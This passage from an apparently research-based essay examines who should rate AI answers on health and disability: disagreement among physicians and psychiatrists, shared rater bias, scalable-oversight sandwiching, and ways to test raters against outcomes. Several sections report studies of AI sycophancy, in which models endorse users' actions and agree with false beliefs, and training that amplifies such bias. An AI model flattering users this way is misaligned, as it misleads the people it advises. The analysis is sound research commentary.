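Of seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least about those on hedging, or expressing uncertainty (19.2%), and most about those on asking the user for missing information (30.0%). They had to judge whether an answer met a criterion, and two physicians can agree that an answer admits uncertainty when neither knows what will happen to the patient. Their agreement about hedging therefore does not show that they know the answers to questions on which medicine is uncertain.

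About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties with no majority view. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate differences of opinion from each physician's own inconsistency. Inconsistency could be a large part of the disagreement. In an earlier study they cite, pathologists who looked twice at the same breast biopsy with atypical cells agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

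The physicians graded only 34 criteria, which OpenAI had chosen because several physicians endorsed them. They may disagree more about the tens of thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation. They also didn't judge whether a criterion deserved its points.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had the broader task of scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing on other replies. Their agreement was still poor, as the intraclass correlations given earlier show.

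To calculate this statistic, researchers split the variance in the ratings into three parts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_\text{replies}}{V_\text{replies} + V_\text{raters} + V_\text{rest}}$$

Here $V_\text{replies}$ is the variance from differences between replies that the raters agree on, and $V_\text{raters}$ is the variance from some raters giving higher scores overall. $V_\text{rest}$ covers everything else, such as carelessness or one rater's dislike of a particular reply. If the three values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.3. Averaging the scores of three raters divides the last two values by three and raises the correlation to 0.56. In Jafari and colleagues' data, averaging raised the highest correlation from 0.295 to 0.556 and the lowest from 0.087 to 0.223.

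A low agreement score can have several causes. Raters may be careless, or they may prioritize different things. One may always score two points lower than another while ranking the replies identically, which a simple adjustment would fix. The replies may also be so similar in quality that raters have few differences to agree on.

The lowest correlation, 0.087, was for "boundaries", which measures how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 3.8, while Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2. C explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

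Jafari and colleagues interpret the psychiatrists' disagreement as principled. In their account, Psychiatrist A mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help, and C stressed that a reply that suits one culture may be wrong for another. The researchers doubt that more training would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. B also noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

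The scores for boundaries support this interpretation, but they don't show that the disagreement was as deep as Jafari and colleagues suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was −0.203 for the psychiatrists, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. But alpha can also be negative if some raters are stricter than others. Suppose A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2. Alpha would be negative, even though they never disagreed about which of two replies was better.

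Clearer questions might have removed part of the disagreement. A and C would presumably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They would still disagree about how much each matters, but a developer could then see that disagreement and decide what to do about it.

The evidence that C applied a consistent philosophy is also weaker than it seems. C gave the highest harm scores, which Jafari and colleagues took as a sign that C considered the replies more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But they describe the scale inconsistently, saying first that 5 is the best score on every factor and then that higher harm scores mean more harm. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies safer than the others did. That seems more likely, since C's average harm scores were above 4.7, and few psychiatrists would find nearly every reply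 about as harmful as the scale allows.

The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, and somewhat more about some of the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues report that they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although the figure for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher. Scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

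The study had only three psychiatrists, one for each philosophy, so we can't distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. The interviews took place after the rating, and people can often find a good reason for a score they have already given. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so inconsistency in their own ratings remains a possible explanation for their disagreement. The rubric was new, and nobody knows which replies would have helped a real person. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say other researchers need to repeat it with more experts. A stronger test would have many psychiatrists describe their approach before rating anything, then check whether those with similar approaches agree more.

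### Why agreement can't establish accuracy

When two physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 22.5% means at least 11% of the judgments are wrong. The error rate could be far higher, because physicians who agree may both be wrong.

Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose every rater scores a reply 0.3 points too high for the same reason, such as a belief they all learned in medical school. Each rater also makes individual errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $n$ raters make these individual errors independently, the typical random error in their average is

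$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The shared bias is the same for everyone, so it doesn't shrink.

| Raters | Random error in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The average of 100 raters' scores is better than one rater's score, but it's misleadingly precise. If a reply deserves a 3, the average will probably be between 3.2 and 3.4, and a developer who calculates the usual margin of error will rule out the correct score.

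Measures of agreement wouldn't reveal the shared bias either. If the true quality of the replies has a standard deviation of 1, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which researchers normally call excellent. It would still be 0.8 if the shared bias were zero or two points. Similarly, if all 186 HealthBench physicians were too lenient by the same amount, their leniency would add nothing to the 2.4% of variance that their identities explained.

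A bias that raises every score equally does little harm when a developer only wants to know which of two replies is better, but a bias that affects only some replies can reverse the ranking. Suppose a newly paralyzed man asks a chatbot what his life will be like. A hopeful reply deserves a 4.0 and a gloomier one a 3.8, but the raters, like many of the doctors surveyed about disability, expect such lives to go badly and take 0.3 points off the hopeful reply. With individual errors as before, the worse reply would score higher about 56% of the time with a single rater and about 92% of the time with the average of 100 raters. Adding raters makes the wrong choice more likely, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score gloomy replies higher.

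AI graders can share a bias too. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four AI graders with human experts across 70,000 ratings of mental health replies. The AI graders systematically gave higher scores than the experts, so averaging all four would not have removed the difference. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, but less so on its empathy, safety and relevance.

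Developers usually check an AI grader by comparing its grades with physicians' grades. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders on five clinical tasks. On one task, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. But without further adaptation, no model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing AI graders against physicians separately for each criterion, which seems sensible, since a grader can be good at spotting a missing dose and bad at judging tone.

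Testing whether an AI grader agrees with physicians shows whether it can stand in for them, not whether they are right. A perfect imitation would reproduce every mistake the physicians share. Using a second group of physicians only partly helps. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups grade the same 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical AI, and an AI grader matched both about equally well, with macro-F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.81. That is good evidence that the grader hadn't just learned one group's quirks, but it can't rule out a mistake common to both groups.

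### Averaging the ratings or keeping them separate

Averaging is the usual way to handle disagreement among raters. It works well for careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but less well when raters want different things from a reply. If one rater gives a reply a 4 for boundaries because it recommends a therapist, and another gives it a 2 because it doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI, the average is 3. The reply would get the same average if both raters found it mediocre, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether they disagreed.

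Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging ratings is a policy choice, because it creates a compromise that no psychiatrist endorsed and nobody deliberately chose. They want developers to record each rater's approach along with the ratings. An existing method called jury learning trains a model to predict how individual raters would respond and lets developers choose whose predicted views to count. Even without such a model, developers could use disagreement as a warning. If experts disagree sharply about replies on suicide, a company could make its chatbot more cautious on that topic or have a person review those conversations.

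Separate ratings would also make benchmarks easier to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that when a benchmark accepts only one label as correct, a model that agrees with a minority of physicians looks the same as a model that made a mistake. They cite research showing that if experts can reproduce the correct labels only 70% of the time, an AI system's measured accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

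One objection to keeping the ratings separate is that a chatbot must still give one answer. It can't send someone who says they want to die three replies from three schools of psychiatry. The developer can't tell from separate ratings which reply to send, and choosing one school for everyone could be worse than averaging. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious about ways to relax.

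The objection shows that developers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that they should choose by averaging. Suppose the psychiatrists give two possible replies these scores:

| | A | B | C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

A developer who wants the highest average would choose reply 1, while one who wants to avoid any reply that a psychiatrist considers poor would choose reply 2. Either rule could be reasonable, but the second may make more sense when a bad reply could contribute to a death. A developer who kept only the averages couldn't apply the second rule or find out later how often the two rules would have led to different replies.

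Keeping the ratings separate has drawbacks. Two graders per case, as in most of the HealthBench data, are too few to show whether a dissenting physician's view is shared by half the profession or by almost nobody. A careless rating also looks the same as a principled one unless the rater explains it or rates the same reply again. This is especially a problem for a rule that follows the lowest score, because one careless 1 can eliminate the best reply. It seems best to keep the individual ratings, have some raters score the same replies twice, and average only where the disagreement turns out to be mostly inconsistency.

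None of this helps with mistakes that all the raters share. If all three psychiatrists wrongly expect a paralyzed man to be miserable, there is no dissent to preserve. A developer could discover the error only by comparing their ratings with what paralyzed people report or with what later happens to them.

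## Who should rate AI answers that affect people's lives

Before deciding how to combine raters' scores, a developer has to choose the raters. Most choose people with credentials, using reasoning that sounds like common sense: doctors know medicine, which makes them better judges of what is good for a patient, so developers should use their ratings to train and test chatbots that answer health questions.

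Being a better judge of what is good for a patient could mean knowing more about what a treatment will do to the patient's body, or knowing more about how much the result will matter to the patient. As earlier sections showed, doctors beat relatives at predicting survival in intensive care but not at guessing patients' wishes. A developer who treats a doctor's overall score as correct needs evidence of both abilities, but usually has evidence only of the first.

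The case for expert raters is still strong when the quality of an answer depends on facts. A reply that misses a heart attack is terrible, even if it is kind and the person with chest pain likes it. Medical knowledge can also correct mistakes about welfare, and it may have done so for the specialists who shared patients' favorable view of life with a colostomy.

### Sandwiching a model between laypeople and experts

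AI safety researchers also rely on experts when they study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Someone who is worse at medicine than a chatbot can't check its advice just by looking for mistakes.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to practice on this problem before models outdo everyone. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably without help from the experts, who judge at the end how well the non-experts did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell in 2019.

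Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, discuss Cotra's example of medical advice. The language model GPT-3 was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. If clinicians confirmed that the advice was sound, the same method might later work on a model that knew more than the clinicians.

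In Bowman and colleagues' own, simpler experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from difficult exams, and others were about a roughly 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth from each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

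No experts took part in this experiment, because an answer key could replace them. That works for exam questions, but there is no answer key for how good someone's life will be after an injury.

Later research has changed what humans contribute. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers questions that span several specialties, so no single expert knows the answer. A cardiologist may still know that one of the options is wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out option about 10% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate the model's error rate by tripling how often it chooses the ruled-out option, even if nobody knows the right answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model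 that writes software requirements.

These methods seem to have remained research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an "upper bound" on the quality of supervision. This assumption can fail when the questions are about welfare. For example, a sandwiching experiment about life after a spinal cord injury might use emergency doctors as the experts. If some non-experts got the model to say that most people with such injuries are glad to be alive, doctors who expect these patients to be miserable would count the answer as a failure, even though the survey of injured people described earlier supports it.

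Disagreements about values cause a different problem. If the South African mothers supervised a model and the pediatricians judged the result, the mothers could succeed only by getting the model to express the pediatricians' values instead of their own.

Even on medical facts, experts may no longer be better than the model. For example, GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on OpenAI's own test of clinical tasks. Judging an answer may be easier than writing one, so doctors might still catch most of a model's mistakes, but developers can't assume they will.

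The software example suggests that non-experts have a distinct role, not a weaker version of the expert's, because only they know what the software is supposed to do for them. A patient is in a similar position with a doctor.

### How training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training on human ratings can make a bias much larger, so slightly biased experts could produce a much more biased model. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but its central theorem applies to any measurable feature of a reply, including how gloomy it is about disability.

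Suppose experts compare pairs of replies to newly paralyzed people. The replies are equally good in other ways, but the experts prefer the gloomier one 60% of the time. In the most common method, the reward model learns a score $r$ for each reply such that

$$P(\text{experts prefer the gloomy reply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\text{gloomy} - r_\text{hopeful})}}$$

For this to equal 60%, $e^{r_\text{gloomy} - r_\text{hopeful}}$ must be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, but with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best possible trade-off gives each reply $y$ the probability

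$$\pi_\text{after}(y) = \frac{\pi_\text{before}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward high scores and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives only these two kinds of reply, training multiplies the odds of a gloomy one by $1.5^\beta$.

| Gloomy replies before training | After, with $\beta = 1$ | With $\beta = 5$ | With $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
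| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

If a developer trains a model hard enough on ratings from experts who only slightly favor pessimistic answers, the model can end up giving pessimistic answers almost every time. If the same experts then test the model, they will probably approve of it.

A company can get the same effect without further training if it has a model write several replies and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of replies are gloomy and the reward model always scores those slightly higher than the rest. The chosen reply will be gloomy 59% of the time if the model writes four replies, and 97% if it writes 16.

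The bias doesn't always grow. Shapira and colleagues' theorem gives the change in how common a feature is, where $g$ is 1 for replies that have the feature and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\ e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance over the original model's replies is positive if replies with the feature tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$. If hopeful replies also tend to be clearer and more complete, they may score higher overall despite the experts' bias, and training would then make gloomy replies rarer. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, though, reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above a correction, and this predicted the direction in which the model's behavior changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same mechanism to a different source of bias in raters' preferences.

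Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. A developer could penalize gloomy replies in the same way, but only after discovering that the experts were too gloomy, which the experts' own ratings can't show. The original model might already have been too gloomy, since it learned from text by people who share the usual expectations about disability.

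### Users who like being told they are right

Users could rate the answers instead. They know what they were trying to find out, they have to live with the consequences, and there are far more of them than experts. If a user says a reply ignored what he cares about most, he is probably right, and a doctor reading the transcript might not have noticed.

But users can also like answers that mislead them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

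Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Those whose behavior the AI endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would teach it to take the user's side.

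It's harder to say that the flattered users were worse off, because nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some people may have been right not to apologize. People may also have rated the other AI lower more because they disliked its criticism than because they liked flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by testing an agreeable AI against one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. Those with the agreeable AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, an average of 5.51 out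 of 7 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeable AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it were more likely to mention feeling understood and ease of conversation, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. Asking people which AI they want to talk to is therefore a poor way to find out which one gives good advice. A developer could get more useful ratings by asking about the advice instead, although flattery also raised quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

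Users may judge AI answers better once they have seen the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than usual. But they rated conversations less favorably than usual when there were signs, such as expressions of regret, that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. The conversations came from different people, so this doesn't show anyone changing their mind, but it fits the idea that people need to learn how advice turned out to judge it well.

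New and regular users of a chatbot may also rate the same answer differently. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

### Therapists, coaches and people with experience of the problem

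If users' ratings mislead because users like pleasant answers, one comparison suggests that professionals' ratings often mislead for the same reason. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, gave 150 American users and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to questions from an online forum. A therapist had written one answer in each pair and an AI model the other, but the researchers didn't mention AI until after the ratings.

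Therapists and users both generally rated the AI's answers higher than the forum answers, including for clarity, support and respect. Therapists also tended to find them more professionally acceptable. A developer who only wanted to know whether people rated the AI's or the forum's answers higher could have asked either group and reached much the same conclusion. The study had too few therapists to show whether they agreed with users about individual answers, and the forum answers may have been worse than what therapists tell their own clients.

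Wang and colleagues also point out that an answer with a poor rating could still be the better therapy. Neither the users nor the therapists knew what had happened to the people who asked the questions. Both groups were wary of the AI despite their ratings. About three quarters of the users would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice people get in therapy.

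The word "expert" can also cover people with very different qualifications. In Kumar, Zhang and colleagues' *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), the experts were people who give everyday advice, such as teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counselors. The researchers acknowledge that these people may not technically be experts. When rating advice on self-discipline, the experts ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies on Reddit. The AI's lead was wider when they considered long-term benefit, but they were guessing, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice. A fitness coach may know which plans clients like but not which ones they still follow a year later.

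People who have lived with a problem could supply some of what professionals lack. The best argument for using them as raters is the size of the gap between how emergency staff imagined life with a spinal cord injury and what injured people reported. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years would probably notice if a chatbot described life in one as a series of medical appointments.

There is little evidence on how such experience affects ratings of AI answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, users who had been in therapy for less than a year had a weaker preference for ChatGPT's answers over therapists' answers than users who had never had therapy. The study didn't find this difference for Gemini's answers. Experience seems to change people's ratings, but the study can't show whether it improves them.

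Experience of one condition also doesn't qualify someone to judge another, as the ratings by lung and diabetes patients showed. Even people with the same condition can disagree, as current and former colostomy patients did. People who volunteer as raters may be doing unusually well, so a developer who recruits three cheerful athletes with spinal cord injuries could end up with a chatbot that is too hopeful. A larger group that includes people who are struggling would be better.

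### Finding out whether the advice helped

Measured outcomes have an advantage over every kind of rater because they can show that all the raters were wrong. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI had also given some advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed it.

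The advice looked safe by professional standards. The researchers had licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors grade sample replies, and trained a small AI model to predict the grades. This automated grader checked every message during the trial and blocked any it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the AI's messages were potentially harmful. Without the automated grader, 22 participants would have seen at least one. The true number could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the flagged messages.

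Yet the advice did no lasting good. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than a control group who had chatted about hobbies, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being, but so did people in the control group who followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

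The advice was no more helpful than small talk, but no one could have told this from the professionals' standards or the users' willingness to follow it. The trial can't show that the advice was useless, because everyone talked to the AI and both kinds of conversation might have been better than none. Participants also had only one conversation, and most of their problems were fairly minor. Someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night could fare much better or much worse.

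The result also depends on when researchers measure well-being and what they compare the AI with. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that people were happier right after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal entry on the same topic, especially when the topic was depression or guilt. A company that ran only this experiment might conclude that its chatbot was good for people. Luettgau and colleagues' trial had a less favorable result because it used a more demanding comparison and measured well-being a few weeks later.

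A trial can show whether one kind of answer helps people more than another on average, but it can't grade a single answer, because nobody knows how the same person would have fared with a different one. Trials are also slow, and it would be wrong to test advice that seems dangerous on people. So developers still need raters for most answers, and can use trials to check whether the answers that raters prefer help people.

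### One answer, several judges

Every group of raters has weaknesses, so it helps to include more than one. A doctor may notice a dangerous dose, while a wheelchair user may notice a false picture of daily life. But it would be better to ask each group only about what it is in a position to judge than to average everyone's scores, because averaging can hide a problem that only one group noticed. Suppose eight wheelchair users give a warm, practical reply a 5, and two doctors give it a 1 because it recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The average is 4.2, so the reply looks excellent. With eight doctors and two wheelchair users, the doctors could just as easily outvote the wheelchair users about what daily life is like.

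In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old man has had no movement or feeling below the chest since a car crash three weeks ago. He asks a chatbot whether his life is over. The table lists six sentences from an invented reply, each with a suggested way for a developer to check it.

| Sentence in the reply | Who or what should judge it |
|---|---|
| "Change position often, because pressure sores can be dangerous." | Spinal injury clinicians |
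| "You won't have any pain below the injury." | Spinal injury clinicians and patients' reports of pain |
| "Most people with severe spinal cord injuries are glad to be alive." | Surveys of injured people |
| "In a few years you'll be as satisfied with your life as you were before." | Studies that follow people from before they became disabled |
| "Getting around town will take more planning than you expect." | Wheelchair users |
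| "You should go back to work as soon as you can." | The man himself |

The advice about pressure sores is a matter of medical fact, so a wheelchair user's opinion of it shouldn't outweigh a specialist's. The reply should fail because its sentence about pain is medically false, however comforting the rest is. But a credential alone doesn't qualify someone to judge that sentence, since some doctors have made the same mistake.

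The sentence about being glad to be alive is a claim about what injured people say, so evidence should settle it, not anyone's opinion. The American research described earlier supports it for an American patient, though the figures are old. For a patient in Uganda, a developer would need to look for local evidence, because most people in one hospital's study there had a poor quality of life.

The similar-sounding promise that he'll be as satisfied as before is much less safe, because the Australian panel study found little sign of such a recovery when a disability was severe and lasting. A doctor who has learned that patients adapt might approve the promise, and so might a wheelchair user who is happy with her own life. The AI could accurately tell him that many people with such injuries have lives they value, without promising that he'll feel the way he used to.

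Wheelchair users are the obvious people to judge the sentence about getting around town, especially if they live somewhere similar. They could also point out what the reply omits, such as how to deal with friends who have stopped calling.

Raters can't decide whether he should hurry back to work, because that depends on what he wants. He may love his job, or he may have been planning to leave it. Raters can judge whether the AI asked him about this or assumed an answer. He can say whether he felt understood, but raters should still penalize the false claim about pain even if he approves of the reply, because he has no way to check that claim.

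His question could also be a sign that he is thinking about suicide. Mental health professionals should judge whether the reply addressed that possibility, even if he would rather not have been asked about it.

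## How to test a rater before relying on the ratings

Before paying clinicians or wheelchair users to rate a chatbot's answers, a developer can test how well they predict the lives of the people those answers are about. For *How do palliative care doctors recognise imminently dying patients?*, White, Harries and colleagues (2018) tested doctors in a similar way. In their online test, built from real patients' cases, 99 palliative care doctors estimated how likely each patient was to die soon. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* gives their average Brier score as 0.237, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The best performers, whom the researchers selected as experts, averaged 0.184.

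All of these doctors had the right credential, so the credential couldn't have identified the better ones. The best performers' score of 0.184 seems to come from the same test used to select them, so some of them were probably lucky. A second test would give a fairer figure.

### Setting up the test

The developer should first write down exactly what raters have to predict, such as whether someone will say their life is good two years after a spinal cord injury. The question "Is this a good reply?" is too vague, because one rater may be thinking about the medical facts and another about how the reader will feel. If the developer needs judgments of both survival and contentment, they should test raters on both, because a professional can be good at predicting one and poor at predicting the other.

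The next step is to collect cases in which the developer already knows the answer and the raters don't. Raters should see each file as it stood on the day of the judgment, without later notes that reveal the outcome. The cases should include people who never returned to the clinic, or the sample will have the same skew that may have misled the professionals. If doctors withdrew a patient's treatment because they expected death, the case can't show whether they were right, so it should be handled separately.

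*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends testing AI judges on cases chosen so that every category appears, including rare ones, and not letting human raters see the AI's output. But adding rare cases distorts measured calibration. If half the people in the test are unhappy, compared with 20% in real life, a rater who correctly expects 80% to be content will look far too optimistic. Giving each unhappy person a quarter of the weight of a contented one would correct this.

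Raters should answer with probabilities, because a phrase like "a guarded outlook" can't be scored. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that the Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe. A rater who thinks the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for rounding up to 100%, where lower is better.

Laypeople should judge the same files, to show whether credentialed raters are more accurate. The developer should also compare the raters' judgments with the base rate among other patients and with a statistical or AI forecast. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees*, physicians estimated patients' survival before and after using a statistical tool. A developer could use this design to find out whether raters improve a forecast or make it worse. An AI forecast needs an extra check because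 the model's training data may include published cases.

One way to compare raters with the base rate is to calculate how much of its error they remove:

$$1 - \frac{\text{rater's Brier score}}{\text{base rate's Brier score}}$$

In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors' 30-day survival estimates had 29% less error than the base rate, and nurses' had 20% less. If a rater's estimates had more error than the base rate, the developer would do better to use the base rate.

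The developer should then score ranking and calibration separately, first for everyone and then for each group of patients. A rater may give both wheelchair users and people with chronic pain a 70% chance of calling their lives good, when 90% of the wheelchair users and 50% of the people in pain do so. If the groups are the same size, the rater is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 points for each group. These checks need many cases, because with only 25 people in a group, chance alone could move the observed rate by 18 points in either direction.

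Finally, the developer should repeat the test, because patients, treatments and raters change. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament in which the best 2% of forecasters in the first year showed no sign of falling back toward the average in the second. That suggests skill, but the researchers had also teamed them with each other, which probably helped. In the small English tournament of public health staff, performance in one round had little connection to performance in the next, so one good result isn't enough.

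### Recalibrate or replace

In the invented group of 100 people with serious injuries, 80 later called their lives good. The professional had given those 80 a 50% chance of doing so and the other 20 a 10% chance, while the layperson had given everyone a 75% chance. To correct these estimates, we divide the group into halves, each with 40 people who called their lives good and 10 who did not.

In the first half, everyone with a professional estimate of 50% was content, and no one with an estimate of 10% was. The fitted rule therefore replaces 50% with 100% and 10% with 0%. Applying it to the second half improves the professional's Brier score from 0.202 to 0. The same method replaces the layperson's 75% with 80%, which improves the score only from 0.1625 to 0.16.

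Certainty would be rash after seeing so few people. A common precaution is to add one imaginary contented person and one imaginary discontented person to each set before calculating the rates. The rule then uses 41/42, or about 98%, and 1/12, or about 8%. It still scores 0.002 on the second half, and one surprising patient would worsen its score less than if it had used 100% and 0%.

Real professionals don't separate people so neatly. Imagine another one who gives 50% to 60 of the 100 people and 10% to the other 40, with these results:

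| Professional's estimate | Content in the first half | Content in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 of 30 (93%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| 10% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

This professional's c-statistic is 0.69. The rule fitted to the first half of the cases replaces 50% with 93% and 10% with 60%. It scores 0.133 on the first half, clearly better than the base rate's 0.16, but 0.160 on the second half, the same as the base rate. A developer who checked the rule only on the first half would have thought the professional's ratings improved on the base rate.

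The rule was still worth having, because the professional's original estimates score 0.378 on the second half and the rule removed their pessimism. The developer would need more cases to find out whether this professional can improve on the base rate.

Recalibration can help when a rater has noticed real differences between people but attached the wrong numbers to them, but it can't supply differences the rater missed. The layperson gave everyone 75%, so any rule that uses only the layperson's estimates will give everyone the same number. A developer should stop using such a rater for this question and could most simply use the base rate instead. The layperson may still be a good judge of something else, such as whether a reply is easy to understand.

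A correction should be based on the rater's own past errors, because a rule that improves one group of doctors' predictions can make another group's worse, as the survival studies showed.

The developer should also choose between telling raters about their errors and correcting their estimates afterwards. If a doctor learns that she is too pessimistic and starts saying 80% instead of 50%, a correction based on her old estimates will make the new ones too optimistic.

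People who rate AI answers usually give scores, not probabilities, but a developer with outcome data can convert the scores to probabilities. If 60% of the people who received answers that a rater scored 4 were better off than they would have been with a standard answer, then a 4 from that rater means 60%. That percentage is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the same person would have fared with the other answer. One conversion rule for all replies also can't correct a rater who marks down only hopeful replies about disability. Those replies need a separate correction, and the developer needs enough of them to fit it.

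### How many cases are enough

To compare two raters who judged the same people, we subtract one rater's squared error from the other's in each case and average the results. The standard error, which measures how much that average would typically vary from one sample to another, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of cases.

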